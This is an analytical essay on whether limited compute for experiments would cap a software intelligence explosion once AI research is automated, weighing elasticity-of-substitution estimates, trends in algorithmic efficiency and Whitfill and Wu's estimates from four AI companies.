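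In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average was 0.9. But researchers are more likely to publish positive, statistically significant results, and when the data are noisy, only large estimates are significant. Correcting for this bias lowered the average to 0.5. When Gechert and colleagues also gave more weight to the methods they consider better, it fell to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6.

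With equal weights, averages of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 imply ceilings of about 500, 2 and 1.3. The last ceiling is hard to believe for AI research, since it means an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could speed up progress by only a third. This is a problem for sceptics who rely on the economic literature, because the estimates that Gechert and colleagues trust most give a ceiling so low that it casts doubt on the comparison with factories.

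### Whether labour replaces more compute in the long run

Davidson doubts the comparison for several reasons. The simplest is that economists typically estimate σ in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas in a software explosion labour would grow by many orders of magnitude. As far as Davidson knows, nobody has tested the CES function over such a wide range, and economists use it more because its mathematics is convenient than because data support its exact form. This objection is sound, but it doesn't favour either side, because σ could as easily be lower than 0.7 as higher when the ratio is far outside the observed range.

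Estimates that cover longer periods tend to find more substitution, which favours a higher value of σ, the elasticity of substitution. A model in Jones (2003), *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, may explain this pattern. Jones treats a production technique as a recipe that works well only at a particular ratio of capital to labour. A factory that buys more machines but keeps the old recipe gains little, so σ is low in the short run. Given time, people find recipes that suit the new ratio. Long-run substitution depends on how easily they can find them.

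Jones shows that σ equals 1 in the long run if the quality of recipes follows a Pareto distribution, in which very good recipes are rare but not vanishingly so. This holds even if no individual recipe allows any substitution. In a simulation with 300 randomly drawn recipes, 1% more capital raised output by about 0.34% along the frontier formed by the best ones, close to the one-third of a percent that the theory predicts.

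Davidson applies this to AI companies, whose research methods suit their current balance of staff and chips. If millions of automated researchers suddenly arrived, they might achieve little at first. They would then look for methods suited to abundant labour and scarce compute. An economy might take decades to make such a change, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems might do it in days or weeks, after which the ceiling would be gone.

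Jones gives a good reason to treat short-run estimates as too pessimistic about the long run. Gechert and colleagues' review rejects Cobb-Douglas, but this is weaker evidence against Jones's view than it seems, because Jones expects measured values of σ to reflect mainly the short run. However, Jones's theory doesn't show that the long run could arrive within weeks. Someone has to discover new recipes for AI research and test them, quite possibly on the same scarce chips.

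The economist Phil Trammell gives a further reason for doubt in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He argues that the tools available at any time limit how much research people can usefully do at once. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test the improvements, probably over several rounds. Automated researchers also need ways to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time gain in coordination, because copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and records directly. Any further gain in coordination would itself require research.

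On Jones's argument, even a completely successful reorganisation would only raise σ to 1. An explosion would still require r above 2 if compute and labour had equal weights, or above 3 if compute had a weight of two-thirds.

Davidson also mentions a thought experiment, credited to Ryan Greenblatt, to show that labour could in principle replace compute entirely. Infinitely many AI researchers could carry out an experiment by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson does not think this is practical. On a fixed stock of chips it also fails in principle, because the researchers run on chips too, and an AI system uses far more compute to multiply numbers by reasoning about them than a chip uses to multiply them directly.

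### Smarter researchers

Economic estimates of σ reflect changes in the number of workers, because a factory that hires mostly gets more workers of the same kind. Automated researchers could also become smarter and think faster, and Davidson thinks compute would limit those gains less. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was a factor of six, which is above the ceiling of five that σ = 0.7 implies for unlimited labour, even though the scenario includes no one better than the best people alive.

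Eight guesses are weak evidence, but having better researchers is different from having more of them. Standard growth models treat researchers' quality and number as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Adding researchers may help even less when they are copies of one model. Trammell warns that copies currently share the same biases, so a large team of them explores fewer directions than an equally large team of people.

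A sceptic can answer that even a better researcher's ideas have to be tested. In the CES function, intelligence that only makes labour more productive runs into the same ceiling as extra workers, and it raises that ceiling only if it gets more out of each experiment. A researcher who learns as much from one experiment as others learn from ten has in effect ten times the compute, which raises the ceiling tenfold. Davidson's objection is therefore valid, but how much it matters depends on how many experiments a better researcher can do without, which the economic estimates don't measure.

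### Low ceilings and other routes

Davidson argues more directly that ρ is close to 0 by considering how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers arrived today. He finds any speed-up below 10-fold implausible and doubts that it would be below 30-fold. The researchers could have much better ideas, design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every layer of the software. A washing-machine manufacturer has no real equivalent of running smaller experiments and would gain much less from optimising everything. Davidson concludes that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

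The contrast with washing machines is a good reason to expect more substitution in AI research than in manufacturing. The numbers 10 and 30 are less well supported, because they are Davidson's own estimates of the quantity in dispute, informed by conversations with AI researchers. The range for ρ depends almost entirely on these two numbers. Someone who thinks that most of the savings are small, or that companies have already made them, can accept a ceiling of 5. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could reply this way and that the reply is worth exploring.

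He also questions whether the CES function has the right structure. When σ is below 1, the scarcest input limits output. But there may be several ways to improve AI, and only one has to work. Researchers might learn enough from very small experiments. They might improve the prompts and tools around a model without retraining it, or use models to produce better data for later models. Each route has its own σ, and the company can choose the one with the highest σ.

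This argument would be strong if one of the routes needed almost no compute and could also produce large improvements, but none clearly does both. Testing the tools around a model means running the model on many tasks, and using models to produce training data also takes chips. The gains from a route can also run out. If better tools make a model three times as useful and further work on them adds little, the company has to return to the routes that need more compute. The argument does show that an estimate for one kind of AI research, such as pretraining, need not hold for the others.

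### How much the remaining uncertainty matters

Forecasters have not settled on a value for σ. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which took about 15 hours to build and write up, assumes a Cobb-Douglas relationship between labour and compute (σ = 1). *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to research, partly to keep the model simple. With compute fixed, a thousand times as many researchers would speed up progress about 32-fold under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, but not at all if compute were the only input.

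Tadepalli sets σ to 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy, but in his model σ describes how well progress on some research tasks makes up for a lack of progress on others, including those that only people can do. He leaves out experiment compute and says his results don't show whether it could prevent an explosion.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that explosive growth can still occur despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. But in their model economic growth also funds more research, and a fixed stock of chips would largely remove this source of acceleration.

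In his 2025 essay, Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. He defines an explosion as software improvements that, in less than a year, achieve what would otherwise take 100,000 times as much training compute. He argues that for any ρ in his range of −0.2 to 0, limited compute would hardly slow the early stages and would make a large difference only once labour had grown by about five orders of magnitude.

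That seems too optimistic, because small differences in pace compound. Suppose software now improves 3.5-fold a year, automation multiplies research labour by 1,000 at the start, and r is 2 (with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5). With equal weights and K fixed, the growth law gives an improvement in the first year of about 130-fold if ρ is −0.2 and somewhat under 3,000-fold if ρ is −0.1. If ρ is 0, it gives an improvement of 17 orders of magnitude, which is surely beyond any physical limit. Only the case where ρ is 0 reaches Davidson's threshold. A 130-fold improvement in a year would still be extraordinary, but the acceleration would already be over, because at ρ = −0.2 and a thousand times today's labour, ε is only 0.2, and progress could speed up further only if r were above 5.

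So if each experiment keeps needing as much compute as it does now, an explosion requires σ to be extremely close to 1 or above it. Davidson's general objections do not establish that σ is this high. His case depends more on the claim that K would not stay fixed, because better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

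## How more efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper

How much computing power an experiment needs depends on the algorithms it uses. Davidson uses this point against the sceptics' third premise in the Forethought essay on compute bottlenecks. He accepts that the stock of chips is fixed but argues that research depends on experiments, whose number can grow. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of the same capability.

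Suppose a test model of a certain capability takes c chip-days to train today. If algorithmic efficiency rises to A times its present level, an equally capable model takes c/A chip-days, so a company with K chip-days for experiments can train KA/c of them. For example, a company that can run 6,000 large experiments a year on its 50,000 chips could run 12,000 once A doubles, with test models as capable as before. If running a model also takes half as much computing, the company can run twice as many automated researchers.

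### How fast training has become cheaper

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by choosing a level of performance and tracking how the computing needed to reach it falls over time. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition, starting from AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their version of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the arithmetic operations each one needed in training to match that score. By 2019 the best of them, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet.

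Efficiency doubled every 16 months over these seven years. Chips improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times better in the same period. Most of the efficiency gain came from learning more from each photograph. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the collection than AlexNet, and half as many operations per pass. GoogLeNet, an earlier network, used more than twice as many operations per pass as AlexNet but was about four times more efficient overall because it needed 11 times fewer passes.

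The figure of 44 is only approximate. AlexNet had almost reached its final score after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how quickly a network changes as it learns. This often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks two- to fourfold, though it barely changed their final scores.

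Other tasks showed faster gains over shorter periods. According to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a design called the Transformer matched the English-to-French translation of a system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute. The training compute needed to match an earlier system fell eightfold in a year for Go, and fivefold in three months for the video game Dota 2. Each comparison involves only two systems, so these results are a weaker guide to the long-run rate.

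The best-known estimate for language models is that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every eight months. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction. Few of those models reached exactly the same score, so Ho and colleagues could not simply compare the ones that reached a given score with the least compute. Instead, they used a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trained on. They assumed that progress makes every model perform as if it were larger and had trained on more text, by a constant percentage each year, and they found the percentages that best fitted the data.

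Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size times the amount of text it is trained on, so the two percentages together give the gain in compute efficiency. The median doubling time for efficiency was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from about 4.5 to 14 months. The median implies that efficiency rises about 2.7-fold a year. The estimate covers only pretraining. Ho and colleagues also found that growth in compute had improved the models more than better algorithms had.

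Newer estimates are mostly higher. To measure abilities other than text prediction, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability, because most tests become too easy within a year or two. On three generations of Meta's Llama models, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.72) raised capability by 0.168 units on average. Among the most capable models, capability at a given amount of compute rose by 0.297 units a year. Better algorithms therefore had the same effect as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, which is a doubling every 4.6 months. Estimates from the three Llama generations ranged from 1 to 50, and using the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones gave about 9.

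Anson Ho, a lead author of both studies, reviewed the evidence again in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho guesses that efficiency now rises about 10-fold a year, counting reinforcement learning and other later training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. A more direct comparison suggests a smaller gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier but scored far higher on a broad test of knowledge.

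The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each level of capability, the essay draws a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. On average, these lines show the compute needed falling close to 60-fold a year, and the essay gives a range of 16- to 60-fold. Official documents have used lower estimates, such as the 2- to 6-fold a year that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes from a 2024 study. By August 2026, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), published estimates ran from 3-fold to 60-fold.

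### Running a model, and paying for it

All these figures are about training, but the number of automated researchers a company can have depends on inference efficiency, or how much computing it takes to run a model of a given ability. Training efficiency and inference efficiency can improve at different rates. A company can, for instance, use more computing to train a small model for longer than would otherwise make sense, so that it becomes as good as a larger one but takes less computing to run.

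In image recognition the two rates were similar. Eth and Davidson's Forethought report cites OpenAI's finding that the computing needed to run a network of fixed quality fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, halving every 15 months. For language models, researchers have usually had to infer the rate from prices, but prices also fall because chips improve, companies accept lower profits, and customers switch to small models trained on the outputs of large ones (distillation).

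Tadepalli collects figures showing that the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests has fallen between 9- and 900-fold a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the part due to algorithms. They looked only at models that anyone can download, because many companies compete to run them, which should keep profits thin. They then removed the effect of better chips, about 1.3-fold a year. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the remaining gain was 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. This estimate covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

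Training costs can also fall much faster than algorithms improve. Hernandez and Brown describe a public contest to train an image-recognition network to a fixed accuracy as cheaply as possible. In less than a year, the cost fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. The number of operations needed to reach that accuracy had fallen only about 10-fold over several years. The rest of the savings came from cheaper cloud computing, newer chips, and keeping the chips busier.

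Of these causes, only better algorithms and busier chips let a company run more experiments on the chips it already has, whereas new hardware and lower profits only reduce the price. Price trends are therefore a poor guide to a software intelligence explosion, even though they are the most striking figures and the easiest to collect.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
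| Hernandez and Brown | Training to a fixed image-recognition score, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining to a fixed score in text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training to a fixed capability across 38 tests | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training of language models (best guess) | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
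| MIRI | Training to a fixed capability, after a first model has reached it | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Tadepalli | Running a model of fixed ability, without the effect of better chips | 3.2-fold | 7 months |
| Price data, cited by Tadepalli | Price of a fixed score, for any reason | 9- to 900-fold | 1 to 4 months |

Several of these rates are close to 3-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares two of them, the eight-month doubling and Gundlach's roughly 3-fold figure, with a guess of about 4-fold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement is encouraging but somewhat accidental, since one figure is for pretraining and another is for running finished models. Tadepalli averages four estimates of both kinds, giving half the weight to Gundlach's, and gets about 2.5-fold a year.

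### Why the estimates differ so much

After two years, a company that began with 6,000 large experiments a year could run 54,000 a year if algorithmic efficiency grew 3-fold annually, and more than 20 million if it grew 60-fold.

Part of the problem is that data are scarce. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and tests seldom stay difficult long enough to compare models many years apart. A trend line fitted to only two or three models can have almost any slope. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would rise 5¹²-fold, or about 240 million times.

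Statistical models use more of the data but depend on their assumptions. The 2025 study's estimate varies widely with how much capability each family of AI models gains from extra compute. Llama 2 gained a lot, which implies that algorithms improve 4-fold a year. Llama 3.1 gained less, so more of the industry's progress must have come from algorithms, and the estimate rises to 20-fold. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was different and trust the 20-fold estimate less, but found no strong reason to leave Llama 3.1 out.

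The 2024 study assumed that all companies have equally good algorithms at any given time. In fact some have better ones, and these companies may also have the most chips. If so, it is hard to tell whether the algorithms or the chips made their models better. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and Ho concedes that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

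The choice of starting model explains much of MIRI's result. When the essay appeared on LessWrong, an online forum, a commenter objected that the result depended mainly on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers were widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models could easily match them with far less. The commenter expected the method to give about the same answer as earlier work if those two models were left out. Both rates are real, but they apply to different questions. For estimating how soon a rival can cheaply copy a new model, the right starting point is the first model to reach a given capability, even if it wasted compute. But a company whose algorithms are already efficient can't expect 60-fold savings a year, because much of that rate comes from removing waste in other companies' models.

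Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, also makes the efficiency figures harder to interpret. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the larger model BERT and needed only 3% as much compute to train. That 30-fold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT had to learn from. Ho suspects that better training data, including text written by other models, accounts for much of the measured progress. Some studies exclude distilled models and still find fast progress, so distillation cannot explain all of it.

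How much an efficiency gain helps with experiments depends on where the gain came from. A researcher testing a new method of reinforcement learning on a model as good as GPT-4 can save computing power by using a distilled model, provided that a suitable larger model already exists. But testing a change to pretraining requires pretraining a model, because distilling one from another would not show whether the change works. The computing power needed for pretraining experiments has therefore probably fallen more slowly than the highest estimates suggest.

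The size of the gain can also depend on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models between 2012 and 2023. They compare this with a 22,000-fold gain over the same period, a figure they take from Ho and colleagues (2024), and attribute most of the difference to improvements whose benefit grows with the compute used. If they are right, the compute needed for small experiments has fallen by much less than the compute needed for large training runs.

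The evidence supports only a rough estimate that pretraining becomes a few times more efficient each year, with perhaps a larger gain when later training is included. Even at 3-fold a year, the number of experiments a fixed stock of chips can run would grow slightly faster than the industry is now adding chips. These gains may not continue at that rate. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of algorithms across computer science in which almost half of the families had barely improved in decades on very large problems, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year.

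### Research input when both sides grow

More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, which changes the mathematics of the compute bottleneck. In the growth law dA/dt = θA^φ × F(K, L)^λ, labour L has so far been assumed to grow with A while experiment compute K stays fixed. Under that assumption, research output has a ceiling if σ is below 1.

Now suppose that the number of experiments also grows in proportion to A. Let K and L be the experiments and automated researchers that the company's chips can support at the start, when A is 1. Later the chips support AK experiments and AL researchers. In the CES function, this multiplies both terms inside the bracket by A^ρ:

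F(AK, AL) = [γ(AK)^ρ + (1 − γ)(AL)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = [A^ρ × (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)]^(1/ρ) = A × F(K, L)

Economists call this property constant returns to scale: doubling every input doubles the output. With this research input, the growth law becomes

dA/dt = θA^φ × [A × F(K, L)]^λ = θF(K, L)^λ × A^(φ+λ)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). It rises over time if φ + λ is above 1, whatever the value of σ. This is the same condition, r > 1, that applies when research needs no experiments.

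The elasticity σ no longer affects the result because the ratio of researchers to experiments stays the same. If a million researchers share 6,000 large experiments a year, there is one experiment for every 167 researchers. After a 100-fold gain in efficiency, the company has 100 million researchers and 600,000 experiments of the same capability a year, which is still one for every 167. Since both have grown 100-fold, the company does 100 times as much research.

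A sceptic who accepts that the compute needed to run an experiment falls as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher concedes a lot, because an explosion then only requires r to be above 1, and most published central estimates are. With experiment compute fixed and equal weights, an explosion required r to be above 2 even when σ was exactly 1, and was implausible when σ was below 1. Faster historical progress would make the new condition easier to meet, because r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Raising efficiency growth from 3-fold to 10-fold a year roughly doubles r, though some of that progress may have come from growth in compute rather than from research.

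The elasticity still affects the speed, because it determines F(K, L) and therefore how much the company gains when automated researchers first replace people. At ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, even an unlimited number of researchers could raise the initial pace only about sixfold. Davidson's argument doesn't change the sceptics' estimate of this first jump, only the prediction of what happens afterwards.

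### A worked example

If ρ = −0.4 and the weights are equal, automation that gives a company 100 times today's research labour, with no change in its experiments, raises its research output to about 3.9 times today's. The labour term, 100^(−0.4), is about 0.16 and the compute term is 1. Their average is 0.58, and 0.58^(−2.5) is about 3.9.

Suppose that A then rises fourfold. If only labour benefits, the company has 400 times today's labour but the same number of experiments, and its output rises by only about 16%, to about 4.5. If experiments benefit too, the company can run four times as many, and its output rises fourfold, from about 3.9 to about 15.7 (calculated from unrounded figures). The gap between the two cases widens as A grows.

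| Rise in A after automation | Labour, in multiples of today's | Research output if experiments stay as costly | Research output if experiments get cheaper too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 4-fold | 400 | 4.5 | 15.7 |
| 16-fold | 1,600 | 5.0 | 63 |
| 100-fold | 10,000 | 5.3 | 392 |

The pace of progress rises less than research output, because ideas get harder to find. If r is 2 (with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5), a given amount of research raises A by half as large a percentage after the fourfold gain as before it, and by a tenth as much after the 100-fold gain. The growth rate of A starts at 3.9 times today's. If experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, it rises to 7.8 times today's rate after the fourfold gain and 39 times after the 100-fold gain. If experiments keep needing as much compute as they do now, it falls to 2.3 times today's rate and then to about half of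 it, despite the 10,000-fold increase in labour.

If software improves 3.5-fold a year today and each experiment keeps needing the same amount of computing power, these assumptions give an improvement of about 15-fold in the first year after automation. If experiments need less computing power as software improves, the formula reaches infinity after about five months. Real software would reach some limit before then, so this is not a forecast, but it shows how much the result depends on the computing power experiments need.

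If r is low, progress slows even when experiments need less compute. With r at 0.7 (and again λ = 1), A rises about 14-fold in the first year but only a little over threefold in the second, even though the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed per researcher. This happens because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the amount of research the chips can support.

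The example uses the same A for experiments and researchers. However, pretraining experiments depend on training efficiency, whereas the number of researchers depends on inference efficiency. If training efficiency doubled while inference efficiency rose fourfold, research output would be 8.5 times today's, roughly midway between 4.5 and 15.7 in proportional terms. If the gap kept widening and σ was below 1, the slower of the two rates would eventually determine how fast research output grew. Tadepalli's figures for the two are close, at 2.7-fold a year for pretraining and 3.2-fold for inference, and Eth and Davidson assume that both kinds of efficiency double about every six months. A gap is still possible, because a company with millions of automated researchers would have good reason to use extra training compute to make them need less compute to run. Such a gap would hold back reinforcement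 learning experiments less, because they mostly involve running a model.

### Experiments of a fixed capability

The argument assumes that experiments on models of a fixed capability stay informative as models advance. In the algebra, each test on a model as good as GPT-3 counts as one experiment, with the same value whether the company's best model is slightly or vastly better than GPT-3. If the assumption is wrong, a company that can run four times as many of these tests is not four times better supplied with experiments.

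If researchers instead had to test their ideas on models that improved along with the company's best model, K would stay fixed in the growth law no matter how much A rose. Research output would then again have a ceiling whenever σ was below 1.

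## Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

Tests that use little computing power, on models as good as GPT-3, may teach a company little once its best model is far more capable. A sceptic can argue that only near-frontier experiments are informative, meaning test runs that are a substantial fixed fraction, such as 1%, of the size of the largest current training run.

Whitfill and Wu give one reason experiments may need to grow with the largest models. Algorithms that suit a model like GPT-2 may be bad for one like GPT-4, so some of what researchers have learned stops being useful as models grow. Epoch AI also considers it a compute bottleneck that some improvements work better at larger scales.

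### How the efficiency gain cancels out

Whitfill and Wu write the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run as

E = x × K_res / K_tra

where K_res is its experiment compute and K_tra is its training compute. The ratio K_res / K_tra is the number of full-size training runs that the experiment budget would cover. The factor x describes how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If they learn nothing from a run smaller than the real one, x is 1. If a run with a thousandth of the compute tells them what they need to know, x is 1,000, and a company with equal amounts of experiment and training compute can run 1,000 experiments instead of one.

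The company in the earlier example has 50,000 chips for experiments, or about 18 million chip-days a year. If its largest training run takes 3 million chip-days (about 33,000 chips for three months), those chip-days would be enough for six such runs a year. If x is 1,000, each experiment takes 3,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips for three days, and the company can run about 6,000 a year.

If algorithms then become 100 times more efficient, the company could train its old model with only 30,000 chip-days. Testing an idea for that model would take 30 chip-days, so the company could run 600,000 experiments a year. But it will probably want to keep using 3 million chip-days for its main run and get a much more capable model. An experiment with a thousandth of that compute takes 3,000 chip-days, so the company can still run only 6,000 a year. The efficiency gain A multiplies experiment compute and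 training compute equally, so AK_res / AK_tra is the same as K_res / K_tra.

The same gain lets the company run 100 times as many automated researchers, so each gets a hundredth as many experiments as before. Research output again has a ceiling if σ is below 1.

Adding chips would not by itself remove this limit. If a company doubles both its stock of chips and the size of its main training run, the ratio between them stays the same, so the near-frontier argument still applies.

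The company could avoid the cancellation for a while by not training more capable models. It could use the efficiency gains to run experiments and researchers with less computing power, then apply everything it had learned in one large training run at the end. Until then, the condition for acceleration would again be r > 1. But the company would have more researchers, not much smarter ones. And after a 100-fold gain in efficiency, each experiment would take 30 chip-days and the final run 3 million, so researchers would be extrapolating from runs a hundred-thousandth the size of the final one. The plan works only if improvements found in such small runs carry over to the large one, which the sceptic doubts.

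### An estimate from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour replaces compute at AI companies, so that the debate would not have to rely on data from factories. They collected data on DeepMind (2014 to 2024), OpenAI (2016 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and the Chinese company DeepSeek (2023 and 2024). They report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, but the years they list add up to only 25.

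The method relies on how companies respond to prices. A company that wants a certain amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. How much more depends on σ:

ln(K_res / H) = σ × ln(w / p) + constant

Here H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If w/p doubles and companies respond by doubling their compute per employee, σ is 1. If they quadruple it, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to their data and took the slope as their estimate of σ. They gave each company its own constant so lasting differences between companies would not affect the slope.

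Whitfill and Wu's data involved a good deal of guesswork. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rental rate per arithmetic operation of the GPUs each company had probably used each year. They added up training compute from Epoch AI's records of notable models. They also assumed that AI systems did none of the research before 2025.

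This baseline version gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace compute. Whitfill and Wu then repeated the exercise with near-frontier experiments in place of compute. The price of an experiment depends on its size as well as on the price of compute, so training compute enters the equation:

ln(K_res / H) = σ × ln(w / p) + (1 − σ) × ln K_tra + constant

If the factor x stays the same from year to year, it becomes part of the constant. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments grew with them.

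Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in their data to see how much their guesses affected the results. The resulting standard errors imply a 95% range of about 1.3 to 3.9 for the baseline version. For the near-frontier version, the top of the range is about 0.7, the value that Erdil and Barnett had borrowed from manufacturing. These ranges may be too narrow, because standard errors are unreliable with only four companies.

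The table shows how the two estimates change when Whitfill and Wu vary the data or the method.

| Variation | σ with compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wage levels used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

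The results in the near-frontier column are qualitatively similar throughout, but those in the other column are not quite as consistent as Whitfill and Wu describe. There, a different way of calculating compute prices lowers the baseline σ from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out values below 1. So even in the version that favours an explosion, the data don't firmly establish that labour can replace compute.

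### Why the same data give opposite answers

The price of compute fell steeply relative to wages over these years, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it. When something gets cheaper and its share of spending rises, buyers are probably using it in place of other things. The baseline version therefore indicates that compute and labour are substitutes.

But training runs grew so fast that near-frontier experiments became more expensive, even though each arithmetic operation became cheaper. Their share of spending still rose, which suggests that labs could not easily replace them with labour. In the near-frontier version, experiments and labour are therefore estimated to be complements.

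For example, suppose that over a decade wages stay the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a company's staff grows 10-fold while its training compute and experiment compute both grow 1,000-fold. Compute per employee has grown 100-fold in response to a 10-fold change in relative prices, so σ is 2. A near-frontier experiment takes 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much. The company runs the same number of these experiments as before, which is a tenth as many per employee. A 10-fold fall in response to a 100-fold rise in price gives a σ of 0.5.

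The two calculations count different things as the input to research, and neither contains a mistake. The estimates can't show which input is the right one to count, because each estimate is already based on an assumption about that.

Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both versions. The baseline has better data. But if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed enormously. This is only weak evidence for the near-frontier version, because Whitfill and Wu did not measure experiment compute separately from training compute.

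### The constant ratio of research to training compute

They assumed that every company in every year had the 1:3 ratio of research to training compute reported for OpenAI in 2024, because they had no separate data.

The estimates of σ don't depend on the ratio being exactly 1:3. If experiment compute had always been nine times training compute, which is roughly how Epoch AI divides OpenAI's spending for 2024, only the constant in the equation would change, and neither estimate would. But both would be wrong if the ratio changed over time. In the made-up example, experiment compute and training compute both grew 1,000-fold. If experiment compute had grown only 100-fold, both versions would give a σ of 1. If it had grown 10,000-fold, the baseline would give 3 and the near-frontier version 0.

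This assumption weakens the near-frontier estimate most. If experiment compute is always a third of training compute, every company can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, x/3. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this in effect holds one of the two inputs constant and could make the estimate badly wrong. If the number of experiments never changes, the data can't show how companies adjusted their experiments to prices, only whether headcounts varied with prices among companies with similar amounts of training compute.

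The assumption also undermines the argument for preferring the near-frontier version. The figures for experiment compute are those for training compute divided by three, so training compute appears on both sides of the equation. Adding training compute was therefore almost certain to change the result. This is probably also why the near-frontier version appears to fit so well, explaining 98% of the variation in the data compared with 86% for the baseline.

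Some evidence suggests that the real ratio changes. According to Epoch AI, the final training run of GPT-5 used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose by more than half between 2024 and 2025. Even with the larger GPT-4.5 run as the benchmark, the number of near-frontier experiments OpenAI could run probably rose considerably in one year.

Whitfill and Wu have since become more cautious. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, describes their 2025 findings as inconclusive. Aside from the quality of the data, the paper describes it as unclear whether the need for experiment compute grows with training compute at all.

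### What the past ten years suggest

Davidson's Forethought essay uses history to answer the near-frontier objection. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If algorithmic progress depended on these experiments, it should have slowed. Davidson sees no such slowdown and takes this as evidence against the objection.

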